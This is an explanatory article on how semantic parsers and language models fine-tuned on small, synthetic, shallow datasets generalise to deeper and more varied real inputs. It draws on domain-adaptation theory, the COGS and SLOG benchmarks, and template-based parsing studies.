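# How models fine-tuned on small, synthetic and structurally simple datasets generalise to complex real-world inputs

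## What it means to train on simple examples and be used on complex ones

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller dataset for one task. These datasets range from a few hundred examples to a few million, and their makers tend to keep each example short, clean and easy to label. The inputs a model receives in use are often long, vague and complicated. Researchers call any difference between training data and real inputs a *distribution shift*, and the practical question is how much of its accuracy a model keeps when one occurs.

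Semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning (a *logical form*), shows how widely training examples can differ from the inputs a model is used on. *On The Ingredients of an Effective Zero-shot Semantic Parser* (Yin, Wieting and colleagues, 2021) describes training pairs that a program generates from templates. One pairs the phrase "Papers in ACL" (a computational linguistics conference) with the database command Filter(paper, venue=acl).

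Now take a sentence from American federal law. A court may ignore the mandatory minimum sentence for certain drug offences if, among other criteria, the defendant "does not have" (A) more than four criminal history points, leaving out points from one-point offences, (B) a prior three-point offence, and (C) a prior two-point violent offence. A parser has to put the "not" somewhere, and there are two candidates (¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and"):

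- the checklist reading, ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C: the defendant has none of the three;
- the combination reading, ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C): the defendant does not have all three together.

Mark Pulsifer had two three-point offences and no two-point violent one. He faced at least 15 years in prison under the checklist reading, but could still ask for less under the combination reading. Federal appeals courts had split four to three over how to read the sentence when the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the checklist reading, by six votes to three, in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). The majority accepted that grammar permits both readings and chose on other grounds, including that A would make no difference under the combination reading, because anyone who has both B and C already has at least five points.

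Researchers try to automate this kind of translation. According to *Legal2LogicICL* (2026), template-based methods generalise poorly to complex legal scenarios, and a later pipeline that relies on surface wording is brittle to paraphrasing.

### Why small training sets come out shallow

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large and mixed body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the narrow dataset. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a given output for each input.

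In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) fine-tuned models of between 220 million and 32 billion parameters to translate English into first-order logic, the usual notation for statements about "all" and "some". One of their 35,964 training pairs matches "Not every student is hardworking" with ¬∀x(Student(x) → Hardworking(x)). Most of the sentences are longer than that, but they average only 87 characters, compared with about 350 for the sentencing provision. The average formula has 1.56 quantifiers (an "all" or a "some").

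Synthetic training pairs come from two sources. Templates, grammars and programs produce *rule-generated data*, where the label is correct by construction because the same rule builds the phrase and the command. *Model-generated data* comes from another model. For example, GPT-4 wrote the roughly 34,000 pairs in MALLS, one of the two datasets that Vossel and colleagues combined. Model-generated wording is more varied, but nothing guarantees that the formula matches the sentence. Yin and colleagues combined the two methods by generating examples with a grammar and paraphrasing them with a second model, which makes the English more natural but no longer guarantees that the label is correct.

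Training examples tend to be shallow, and the first reason is that deeply nested ones cost more to label. In *From Statute to Control Flow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six legally trained annotators mark which clause overrides which in 2,290 items of legal and policy text. This took about 232 expert-hours, or roughly six minutes an item, even though a language model had drafted every annotation. Provisions with exceptions nested four or more deep took a disproportionate share of the time, so a project with a fixed budget can label many more shallow examples than deep ones.

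Grammars take almost no compute to run, but they have a different limit. The usual method lists every program the grammar allows up to some depth, and the list grows exponentially with depth. If each extra level multiplied the number of programs by ten (an invented figure), six levels would give a million programs and nine would give a billion. Yin and colleagues stopped at a depth of six, and even then kept only the examples whose wording a language model rated most probable. Models can't be relied on to write the deeper examples instead. *FOL2NS* (2026), which describes a system for generating sentences from formulas, lists extreme nesting among the system's weaknesses.

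Cleaning can then remove difficult examples. Schwarz and Strötgen (2026), in *ANNOTARES*, labelled conditions and consequences in German statutes, where the average sentence has around 40 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Annotators could flag a sentence as "unsure", and the researchers removed all the flagged sentences, which were only seven, and kept 539. The automatic filter of Yin and colleagues has a similar bias. It discards a paraphrase if the parser from the previous round cannot recover the right program from it, which removes garbled sentences and, presumably, some good ones in a style that the parser has not learned.

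### Four differences that are easy to run together

"The real inputs are harder" can mean several things, and they call for different repairs.

A *structural gap* exists when real inputs need combinations or depths of structure that the training data lacks. Yin and colleagues give the example of a grammar that produces "Paper by Jane" while a user asks for a "Paper coauthored by Peter and Jane". Every word may be familiar, but the training data contains no program with two authors for one paper.

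A *language gap* occurs when an input has a familiar structure but new wording. For example, a grammar generates "Author that writes paper whose topic is NLP", where a person would say "Author that works on NLP". Both phrases mean the same thing and map to the same program. Spelling mistakes and missing punctuation are also language gaps.

Ambiguous or incomplete inputs pose a different problem because they have no single right output. A perfect parser given only the sentencing provision could not determine which formula the Supreme Court would pick. It would need the rest of the statute and the sentencing guidelines, and seven appeals courts that had all of this still disagreed. More training pairs cannot fix this problem, but providing more context or allowing the model to answer "ambiguous" might. Chen and colleagues labelled such cases as ambiguous instead of deleting them.

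Very plain sentences can also lack information the model needs. Vossel and colleagues' data contains 62,981 distinct predicates (names such as Hardworking) in only 49,950 pairs. A model that writes Diligent(x) where the answer key has Hardworking(x) has interpreted the sentence correctly but guessed the wrong name. When the researchers supplied the list of expected names, performance rose by 15–20%.

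Last, the *correct labelling* may change, so that the same input needs a different output. In 2021 the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted the combination reading of the sentencing provision. A training set labelled there in 2022 and checked by competent lawyers would have contained the formula ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C), which has been wrong since March 2024. In more ordinary cases, two teams follow different annotation guidelines, or two people disagree on which emails count as spam.

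Real inputs usually combine these differences. The sentencing provision has an exception inside a list inside a negation, uses drafting language that no template would produce, and is ambiguous.

### What theory can and cannot guarantee

Some invented numbers make the theory easier to follow. Suppose that 70% of real inputs are shallow and a fine-tuned model gets 95% of them right, while the other 30% are nested and it gets 10% of those right. Its real accuracy is

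0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 10% = 66.5% + 3% = 69.5%.

If the developers test the model on held-out data from the same shallow grammar as the training data, the test set has no nested inputs and the reported accuracy is 95%. Collecting more test examples from that grammar would only make the 95% estimate more precise. Accuracy in real use also depends heavily on the share of nested inputs. If they made up 5% of the total, the same model would score 90.75%, and its near-complete failure on them would be easy to miss.

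*Covariate shift* means that the frequencies of inputs x differ between training and use, while the relation from x to the correct output y stays the same: p_train(x) ≠ p_real(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_real(y | x). Structural and language gaps fit this definition. Ambiguity also fits, provided that the sentence would have been just as ambiguous in the training set. A change in the correct labelling does not fit.

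The classic remedy for covariate shift uses the *density ratio*,

w(x) = p_real(x) / p_train(x),

which states how many times more common an input is in use than in training. Training multiplies each example's loss (the penalty for a wrong output) by w(x). If some type of question makes up 10% of the training set and 40% of real use, each example of it counts four times. The method works because p_train(x) × w(x) = p_real(x), so the weighted average over training data equals the plain average over real data.

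That cancellation fails wherever p_train(x) is zero, because there is no training example to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the reweighted loss then understates the true loss for every possible classifier. In the 70/30 example, suppose the training set exactly matches the shallow part of real use. Every training example then gets a weight of 0.7, so reweighting doesn't change which model has the lowest training loss. The reweighted error is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5%, while the true error is 30.5%.

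Adding a few nested examples to the training set helps less than one might hope. If 30% of real inputs are nested but only one training example in a thousand is, each nested example gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.001 = 300, and in a set of 5,000 examples five sentences carry 30% of the total weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns of this sensitivity to a few data points, or even one. Fang and colleagues propose adding labelled real examples from regions the training data doesn't cover, which is sensible but still requires paying for labels.

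A more general result bounds the error on real inputs without assuming covariate shift. Leaving out a term for sample size, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any classifier h that the training procedure could return,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ.

"Source" means the training distribution and "target" the distribution in use. The term d is the HΔH-divergence, where H is the set of all classifiers the procedure could return. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the largest difference between these rates for any pair is ½ d. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two distributions that any single classifier in H achieves. That classifier, h*, is called the best joint hypothesis.

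The proof starts from the fact that, on target inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on target inputs than on source inputs, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its source error, the source and target errors of h* (which together make λ) and ½ d. The theorem concerns yes-or-no classification, but the proof depends only on whether each output is right and whether the two outputs are the same, so it also applies to parsers whose formulas either match the correct one or don't.

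If the training data leaves out the 30% of real inputs that are nested, H may well contain two classifiers that agree on every shallow input and disagree on every nested one. Then ½ d is 0.30, and the bound is 5% + 30% + λ. A model that got every nested input wrong would have a real error of 33.5%, which is within the bound. The bound is therefore correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the model gets any nested input right. If all real inputs were nested, ½ d would reach 1 and the bound would exceed 100%.

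One can estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The λ term is large when the correct labelling changes between training and use, because any single classifier must then be wrong on some inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled target data.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which training inputs lie at the odd multiples of a tiny distance along a line, all with label 0, and real inputs lie at the even multiples, all with label 1. No input appears in both sets, so the labels never conflict and covariate shift holds. The points interleave so finely that d is close to zero. Yet if the classifier is a cut-off point on the line, the one that fits the training data best is wrong on nearly every real input,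 and no unlabelled data would reveal the problem. The paper also proves that neither covariate shift with a small d nor covariate shift with a small λ is sufficient for any algorithm that has no labelled target examples. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) reaches a related result for generated training data.

These are worst cases. A pretrained model was trained on many nested sentences before fine-tuning, and it may handle them well even if the fine-tuning set has none. The theorems don't settle whether it does, so experiments are needed.

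### Two controls for reading a lower score

If a model scores 95% on test data like its training data and 69.5% on real inputs, part of the 25.5-point drop may come from the difficulty of the new test set rather than a failure to generalise. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides such drops into three parts: a larger share of familiar but hard examples, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training.

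Nested text is hard even for models without narrow fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues scored how well GPT-5.2 attached conditions and exceptions to the right clauses, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.22 on passages without exceptions, 0.18 with a single exception and 0.07 when exceptions had their own exceptions. They report that nesting lowers performance even when the passages are equally long. People find it difficult too. Where two annotators worked independently, their first attempts at the overall pattern of exceptions matched only 65.9% of the time.

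The *ceiling* deals with difficulty. It is the score of the same kind of model after training on the target inputs themselves, measured on the same test set. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts such as photographs from new wildlife cameras or tissue slides from new hospitals, uses comparisons of this sort because they hold the test data fixed. The other control is the *untuned base model*, the pretrained model before fine-tuning, again on the same test set. In the invented example the results might look like this:

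| Model | Shallow inputs | Nested inputs | Real mix (70/30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on shallow data | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Ceiling: fine-tuned on real data | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
| Untuned base model | 60% | 40% | 54% |

Of the 25.5 points, 10.5 are due to the difficulty of the inputs, because a model with the right training data loses them as well. The other 15 are due to the shift. The bottom row shows that fine-tuning raised the overall score by 15.5 points but cut accuracy on nested inputs from 40% to 10%, so the model had some of the ability beforehand and the training suppressed it. The ceiling could not show this, because the same 10% would be a small gain if the base model had scored 5% on nested inputs.

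Comparing a system with a ceiling, here the score of a parser trained on real labelled questions, can change how good the system looks. On SCHOLAR, a set of questions to an academic database, Yin and colleagues trained a parser without any labelled real questions, and it reached 75.5%. That is only 4.2 points below the ceiling of 79.7%, so the result is better than it looks on its own. But the parser that set the ceiling had only 579 real questions to learn from and would probably have done better with more, so its score is a reference point rather than the best achievable score.

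The base-model control must use the same base model that was fine-tuned, and the prompt must make the expected output format clear. Otherwise, the comparison measures something other than the effect of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that language models specialised for law scored below 0.05 at linking clauses correctly, while general-purpose models scored between 0.20 and 0.25. They suggest that legal fine-tuning favours a lawyerly tone over precision. That may be so, but the specialised and general models were built from different base models, so isolating the effect of legal training would require testing each specialised model against its own base.

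## Sentences nested more deeply than any in training

The theorems leave open whether a model can parse sentences nested more deeply than any in its fine-tuning set. Researchers test this with synthetic benchmarks. They generate English sentences and their logical forms from a grammar and keep certain structures only for the test, so they know exactly which structures the training data lacks.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, generated 24,155 training examples. The logical form for "A cat smiled" is

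cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

where x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and x₁ is the *agent* of that event, the one who does it. A *theme* is whatever the event happens to. The number in each variable is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero.

Of the 21 kinds of test in COGS, 18 only put a word in a new place. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and an object in the test. The other three require new structure. Small networks that Kim and Linzen trained from scratch got 96–99% of new sentences from the training grammar right, but only 16–35% of the sentences in the 21 kinds of test. Later models improved mostly on words in new places. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) reports that Google's pretrained T5 model, after fine-tuning, got 83% on COGS overall but 3% on the structural kinds.

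Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, therefore built a benchmark with 17 structural kinds and 1,000 test sentences for each. Six of them concern nesting, in three constructions:

| Construction | Depth 2, in training | Depth 3, held back |
|---|---|---|
| Clause recursion | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. |
| Prepositional-phrase recursion | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |
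| Centre embedding | Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased. | Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog that Max fed liked chased. |

Centre embedding puts one clause in the middle of another, which separates words that belong together. In the training sentence, the dog liked the horse, and the horse chased the cat.

COGS has only the first two constructions, with depths 0 to 2 in the training set and 3 to 12 in the test set. SLOG adds depth 4 to the training set and tests on depths 3 and 5 to 12. Its 32,755 training examples also include relative clauses attached to objects ("Noah saw the cat that froze") and questions about the subject or direct object of a simple verb ("What did Emma see?").

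Li and colleagues tested a Transformer (the network design behind most current language models) trained from scratch, along with fine-tuned versions of T5 and of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. They also tested the AM-Parser, which has composition rules built in. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, later added a parser based on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update themselves from their neighbours. The scores are percentages of correct logical forms:

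| Test | From scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 3 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Clauses, depth 3 | 55.2 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Clauses, depth 5–12 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 0 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100 | 100 |
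| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| All 17 kinds | 27.1 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 |

The four systems that Li and colleagues tested all scored above 99% on new sentences of the kinds they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed any of this. The table is a limited guide to practice, because T5 and this LLaMA are far weaker than current models and the deepest tests go well beyond ordinary English. According to Li and colleagues, nesting in ordinary English rarely exceeds five levels, and centre embedding generally stops at two.

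### Depth, length and notation

Length explains part of the failure on deeper sentences, which are longer and have longer logical forms. The longest logical form in SLOG's training set has 229 tokens, and the longest in its test set has 599. Li and colleagues split the deep tests at 229 tokens, and all three Transformers scored 0% on the longer outputs. On the shorter outputs, T5 scored 37.0% for prepositional phrases, 17.7% for clauses and 0% for centre embedding, and LLaMA scored 46.0%, 40.2% and 0%.

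The tests at depth 3 separate the two causes better. The training set has examples at depths 2 and 4, so a sentence at depth 3 is no longer than some the model has trained on. The Transformer trained from scratch still got every centre-embedded sentence at depth 3 wrong. Older recurrent networks had a similar weakness. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues varied length and depth independently in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (2021). All six types of network coped with longer dependencies between subject and verb, but none generalised systematically to deeper trees.

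Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that COGS partly measures something other than understanding sentences. COGS numbers its variables by word position. If the highest variable in the training set is x₄₇, a longer test sentence needs x₄₈, a symbol the model has never had to produce and whose internal representation is still random. Models that learn a separate representation for each position in a text have the same problem with positions that never appeared in training. The number does not affect the meaning, since truck(x₃) and truck(x₄₈) both mean only that there is a truck.

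To fix this, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables. In "Emma saw the dog", the dog is x₃, but it gets a higher number when the sentence follows another one. The combined example is no more deeply nested than its parts. They added as many as 3,072 such examples. Before this change, their Transformer scored 0.4% on clause recursion and 8.4% on prepositional-phrase recursion. Afterwards, the small networks handled new depths well and far surpassed the best published results, so much of the apparent failure on depth in COGS was a failure on length and unfamiliar symbols.

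The third structural test in COGS moves a prepositional phrase from the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", to the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". In training, these phrases come late in the sentence and always go with high variable numbers. Wu and colleagues spread them over more positions by moving some objects to the front of their sentences and inserting filler words such as "um", and accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5%. They concede that the test may be unfair, because a learner who has seen these phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that English allows them only there.

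ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, includes these repairs and replaces the position numbers with random ones. The subject test remains hard. The Transformer scores 4.5% on it, and an older recurrent design scores 13.4%. Random numbering also makes the task harder, because a model can no longer copy a number from the word's position and must track which number stands for which thing. Wu and colleagues did not test centre embedding, which COGS lacks.

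SLOG addresses part of the objection. Its scoring ignores variable names and term order, which alone raises T5's score from 23.4% to 40.6%. Li and colleagues also tried logical forms without variables, where "A cat slept" becomes sleep(agent=cat). In that notation, T5 scored 72.7% overall and LLaMA 71.3%. T5's score on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from 0.8% to 73.2%, so the fine-tuned model could handle much of the structure but had trouble writing it in the original notation. The Transformer trained from scratch barely improved, scoring 28.7% overall.

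T5 still reached only 7.8% accuracy on deep centre embedding, and LLaMA 9.4%. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) first trained T5 to make synthetic changes to sentence structure. This raised its accuracy on deep centre embedding by 8 to 14 percentage points, also without variables.

The simpler notation has a cost, which Wu and colleagues illustrate with "A zebra needs to walk":

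need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))

Here xcomp marks what the zebra needs. The formula cannot show whether the zebra that needs something and the zebra that walks are the same animal. SLOG avoids the problem by excluding sentences that repeat a noun, but real text does repeat nouns. The notation also cannot express "Every zebra ate its meal". Li and colleagues recommend the original notation for this reason. High scores on the variable-free notation overstate what a parser could do with a contract or a statute, where it matters whether two clauses concern the same person.

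### A parser with composition rules built in

The AM-Parser gets round the problem of long outputs because its neural network never writes the logical form. Take "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor":

1. The network labels each word with a small piece of graph that has open slots. The label for "on" has one slot for the thing underneath and one for whatever the phrase describes.
2. It predicts a tree of links between the words, which determines what goes into each slot. "Floor" fills a slot of the second "on", and that phrase attaches to "table".
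3. A fixed program works up the tree. It fills slots and attaches modifiers until it has a single graph, from which it reads off the logical form.

A fourth or a twelfth prepositional phrase needs the same label and the same kind of link as the second. The learned part therefore makes more decisions of the same kind, and the program in step 3 can handle any depth. T5 instead has to produce the whole formula token by token, and nothing in its design makes it handle the twelfth phrase like the second.

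The guarantee covers only structures that the rules and labels can express. In "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", the word "what" is the object of "saw", so the link between them crosses the main verb "say". The version of the AM-Parser that Li and colleagues used cannot build trees with crossing links and scored 0% on these questions. A version that can build such trees scored 36% but did worse on most other tests.

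Learned labels cause further errors. In phrases like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", the parser needs a label for "gave" that is rare in training, and it again scored 0% on these. On questions with verbs like "give", accuracy ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the random starting point of training. So the distribution shift remains, but in the labels of single words rather than in whole sentences.

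*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, July 2026) supports this reading. Its parser keeps the division between learned labels and fixed rules, but its labels record whether a word combines with a partner on its left or right. With the same underlying language model as the AM-Parser, it scored 75.9% on SLOG, and a stronger model raised this to 90.7%. With the weaker model, it scored 96.9% on the "gave a cake to" construction but averaged 17.7% on clauses nested 5 to 12 deep, with a standard deviation of 34.7 points between training runs. The stronger model raised the average on these clauses to 64.8%. Fixed rules work the same way at every depth, so these failures must come mainly from wrong labels.

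### Scores that average success and failure

The cellular-automaton parser learns more of the process. A pretrained language model first turns each word into a vector, which the parser reduces to one of 32 codes. Each position then repeatedly updates its state based on its own state and those of its two neighbours, and finally outputs one of 24 grammatical types. The updating uses no hand-written rules, as Wei says of the whole system, but a hand-designed grammar supplies the training targets and a fixed procedure turns the final types into a logical form.

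Across ten training runs, 15 of the 17 kinds of test had exactly the same score every time. This made it possible to look inside the intermediate scores. On questions that contain a noun phrase with a modifier the parser got 41.4%, which looks like a skill half learned. Wei sorted the 1,000 test questions by what they ask about:

| What the question asks about | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
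| The subject of an active verb ("Who ate a cake on the table?") | 164 | 100% |
| Someone or something in a passive sentence | 250 | 100% |
| An object of an active verb ("What did the cat on a table see?") | 586 | 0% |

Wei's finer division has ten sub-patterns, six with a score of 100% and four with a score of 0%, so the overall score of 41.4% is the share of test questions that belong to the six (414 out of 1,000). The 4.7% score for relative clauses in subjects splits in the same way, into 47 successes and 953 failures. More training examples of the patterns that already work would presumably change neither score.

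Wei attributes the failures to combinations missing from the training set, but he describes that set incorrectly. In both of his papers, he says that the set is identical to COGS's and has no relative clauses or questions. Li and colleagues list both constructions among its contents, and Wei's parser could hardly have learned its label for question words without examples of them.

The idea that training coverage limits what the model can generalise to still holds after the correction, though the gaps in coverage are narrower than Wei thought. The training set has no questions with verbs like "give" and no full sentences with a modifier on the subject. In a question like "What did the cat on a table see?", the question asks about the object, so only the subject can take the modifier. Most of the 586 failures seem to fall into one of these two gaps.

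Clean splits of this kind partly reflect the design of the parser. With only 32 codes, many sentences that differ in wording become nearly identical inputs, so they succeed or fail together. T5's averages also hide large differences, but less extreme ones. Its 53.8% on prepositional phrases in indirect objects combines three constructions:

- "A fish was given to a cat on the mat": 97.5%;
- "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat": 50.5%;
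- "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish": 9.7%.

In the last of these, "the mat" comes between "gave" and "a fish". Li and colleagues found that Transformers tend to connect a verb to the nearest noun, and often interpret "A cat on the mat froze" to mean that the mat froze.

### Adding variety or adding the missing structure

If missing combinations cause the failures, developers can change the training data instead of the parser. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, tested whether other kinds of noun phrase help a model with one it has never met in subject position. They trained small Transformers from scratch on versions of COGS in which prepositional phrases still occurred only in objects, and measured accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects. Each row keeps the additions of the rows above it:

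| Added to the training set | Accuracy on phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone", in subjects and objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row controls for size. Its training set has 60% more sentences than the original, which scored 2.1%, so adding sentences did not by itself raise the score. Verb tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and the small gain from them is within the variation between runs. Moisio and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained on many kinds of noun phrase in the same roles before it treats them as interchangeable. This favours generating synthetic data with more varied structures over generating more sentences with the same structures.

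Moisio and colleagues also dispute part of the ReCOGS explanation. Wu and colleagues had added phrases like "painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects, and thought the gain came from the new word positions. When Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 32.0% accuracy. When they kept the phrases only in subjects, which still supplied the early positions, accuracy fell to 0.2%. The results with "um" showed that positions matter somewhat, but this experiment is good evidence that they were not the main source of that gain.

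More varied training data has not yet solved deep nesting. On 13 of SLOG's 17 kinds of test, the changes to the data and notation raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%, and accuracy on centre embedding at depth 3 rose from near zero to around 80%. But Moisio and colleagues left out the tests at depths 5 to 12, because those contain variable names that never occur in training.

Augmentation by recombination tries to generate the missing structure from the training examples. GECA, which Jacob Andreas published in 2020, looks for fragments that appear in the same contexts. If the data contains "The cat slept" and "The dog slept", then "cat" and "dog" probably belong to the same category. GECA then takes another example with "cat", such as "Emma saw the cat", and replaces "cat" with "dog" in both the sentence and its logical form. According to Moisio and colleagues, its fragments are at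 most two consecutive tokens long, so it cannot detect that "a cat on a mat" is interchangeable with "a cat".

CSL, a method that Qiu, Shaw and colleagues published in 2022, works with whole phrases:

1. It infers a grammar from the training pairs. Each rule matches a pattern of English with a pattern of output, for instance "a noun phrase can consist of a noun phrase, 'on' and another noun phrase".
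2. It estimates how probable each rule is.
3. It samples new sentences together with their logical forms. Because the rule for "on" can apply to its own result, some samples have deeper nesting than any training example, and others have the phrase in the subject.
4. It adds the samples to the original data and fine-tunes T5 on both.

Qiu and colleagues used the COGS format without variables, in which models score much higher. Wu and colleagues call these scores partly illusory because the format does not distinguish one zebra from two. A grammar of this type needs a separate step to insert COGS's variables. Moisio and colleagues also note that the method succeeds by adding recreated test structures to the training set, so T5 no longer has to generalise to them. This weakens the result as evidence that T5 can generalise, but it is what a developer wants if the inferred grammar is right.

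The grammar also limits the examples that recombination can produce. Li and colleagues point out that CSL builds its examples from phrase-structure trees, which, like the AM-Parser's trees, rule out crossing links. They expect CSL to have similar difficulties with questions such as "What did Ava say that the cat saw?"

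## Parsers trained on template sentences and used on people's own wording

In COGS and SLOG, grammars produced both the training and the test sentences, so the tests had new structures but familiar wording. Real users bring their own wording as well. Developers of a new database interface usually have no users yet, and so no real questions to train on. Wang, Berant and Liang (2015), in *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight*, described a way to start without them:

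1. The developer writes a short lexicon with a phrase for each property in the database, such as "publication date" for publicationDate. This takes about half an hour.
2. A general-purpose grammar combines the entries into programs, up to a set depth. It gives each program a *canonical sentence*, which is clumsy but states the meaning exactly.
3. Crowd workers rewrite the canonical sentences in natural English.
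4. A parser trains on the rewritten sentences, paired with their programs.

The resulting benchmark, OVERNIGHT, has 12,602 rewritten sentences from seven domains, such as calendars, restaurants and basketball statistics. A later application of the same recipe to questions about US geography shows what happens to the wording (the program is in simplified notation):

- Program: argmax(type.river ⊓ traverses.california, length), which selects the rivers that run through California and takes the one with the greatest length.
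- Canonical sentence: "river that traverses california and that has the largest length"
- Crowd worker: "What river that traverses California has the largest length?"
- Real question: "What is the longest river in California?"

The worker's sentence is correct, but it keeps almost every word of the canonical one.

The parser that Wang and colleagues trained answered 59% of the test questions correctly on average, but those questions, like the training data, were rewritten canonical sentences. As a harder test, workers made up their own calendar questions. The grammar could express only 52% of the 181 usable ones. Some of the others used relative times ("What time is my next meeting?"), and some asked about things the grammar lacked, such as a meeting's agenda. On the questions that the grammar could express, the parser scored 46.3%, against 74.4% on the rewritten sentences. Overall, it answered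 about 44 of the 181 questions correctly (24%).

### How much each gap costs

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, separated the effect of the programs from the effect of the wording. If z is a program and x a sentence, the probability of a pair is

p(x, z) = p(z) × p(x | z).

Generated data can differ from real use in which programs occur and how often, p(z), or in how a given program is worded, p(x | z). Yin and colleagues later called these differences the *logical gap* and the *language gap*. The logical gap includes both missing structures and wrong frequencies. For example, 55% of the generated programs for GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, contain a negation, compared with 1% of the real ones.

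Herzig and Berant found that missing structures were the most serious part of the logical gap. For SCHOLAR, a dataset of questions to an academic database, a depth limit of 5 gave 2,283 examples, which covered the programs of 64% of the real questions. A program counts as covered if the generated data contains the same program with other names in it. A limit of 7 would have covered 95%, but it would have produced 655,516 examples, which would have cost about $39,000 to rewrite at six cents each. With the limit at 5, the parser got 65.6% of the covered questions right and 5.2% of the uncovered ones. On GeoQuery, the figures were 78.7% and 10.7%.

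To isolate the language gap, they took the programs of the real questions and had 12 graduate students reword the canonical sentences. The table compares the resulting parser with others, by the percentage of real test questions that each answered correctly:

| Training data | GeoQuery | SCHOLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| Programs of real questions, students' wording | 77.7 | 73.5 |
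| Programs from the grammar, crowd workers' wording | 61.9 | 40.8 |
| Real questions that workers matched to canonical sentences | 72.0 | 69.2 |

The difference in wording alone lowered scores by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on SCHOLAR. The further drops of 15.8 and 32.7 points in the third row come mostly from differences in the programs, though the crowd workers probably also kept closer to the canonical wording than the students, who were told to change it a lot. All the parsers scored above 80% on held-out data of the kind they were trained on.

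The last row shows Herzig and Berant's own remedy, which reverses the workers' task. A similarity model proposes five canonical sentences for each real question, and a worker picks the one that means the same. The training data therefore has real wording, and labelling both datasets cost $155, compared with $515 for the rewriting. But the method requires a log of real questions, which a new application does not have.

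### Closing both gaps without human labels

Yin and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with BART, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to produce paraphrases far from the original wording. They also added rules for idioms to the grammar, so that a canonical sentence could already contain a phrase like "most recent". These rules also leave more of the depth limit for the rest of the program. For example, asking where an author mostly publishes involves counting papers and comparing the counts, but a single rule now produces the whole phrase. On SCHOLAR, the canonical data covered 90.6% of real programs, up from 80.6%.

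For the logical gap, they relied on choosing well among the programs up to depth 6. At each depth, they grouped the sentences by program template, scored them with the language model GPT-2, and kept the 2,000 groups whose best sentence was most probable. Each of the lower rows in this table changes one part of the system:

| Version | SCHOLAR | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.8% | 72.8% |
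| No rules for idioms | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| Random choice of programs | 69.7% | 65.5% |
| Earlier paraphraser, closer to the original wording | 69.9% | 62.3% |

These scores come from the datasets' original training and validation questions, which the parser was not trained on. On the GeoQuery test set, the full system reached 74.1%, where the ceiling was 81.9%.

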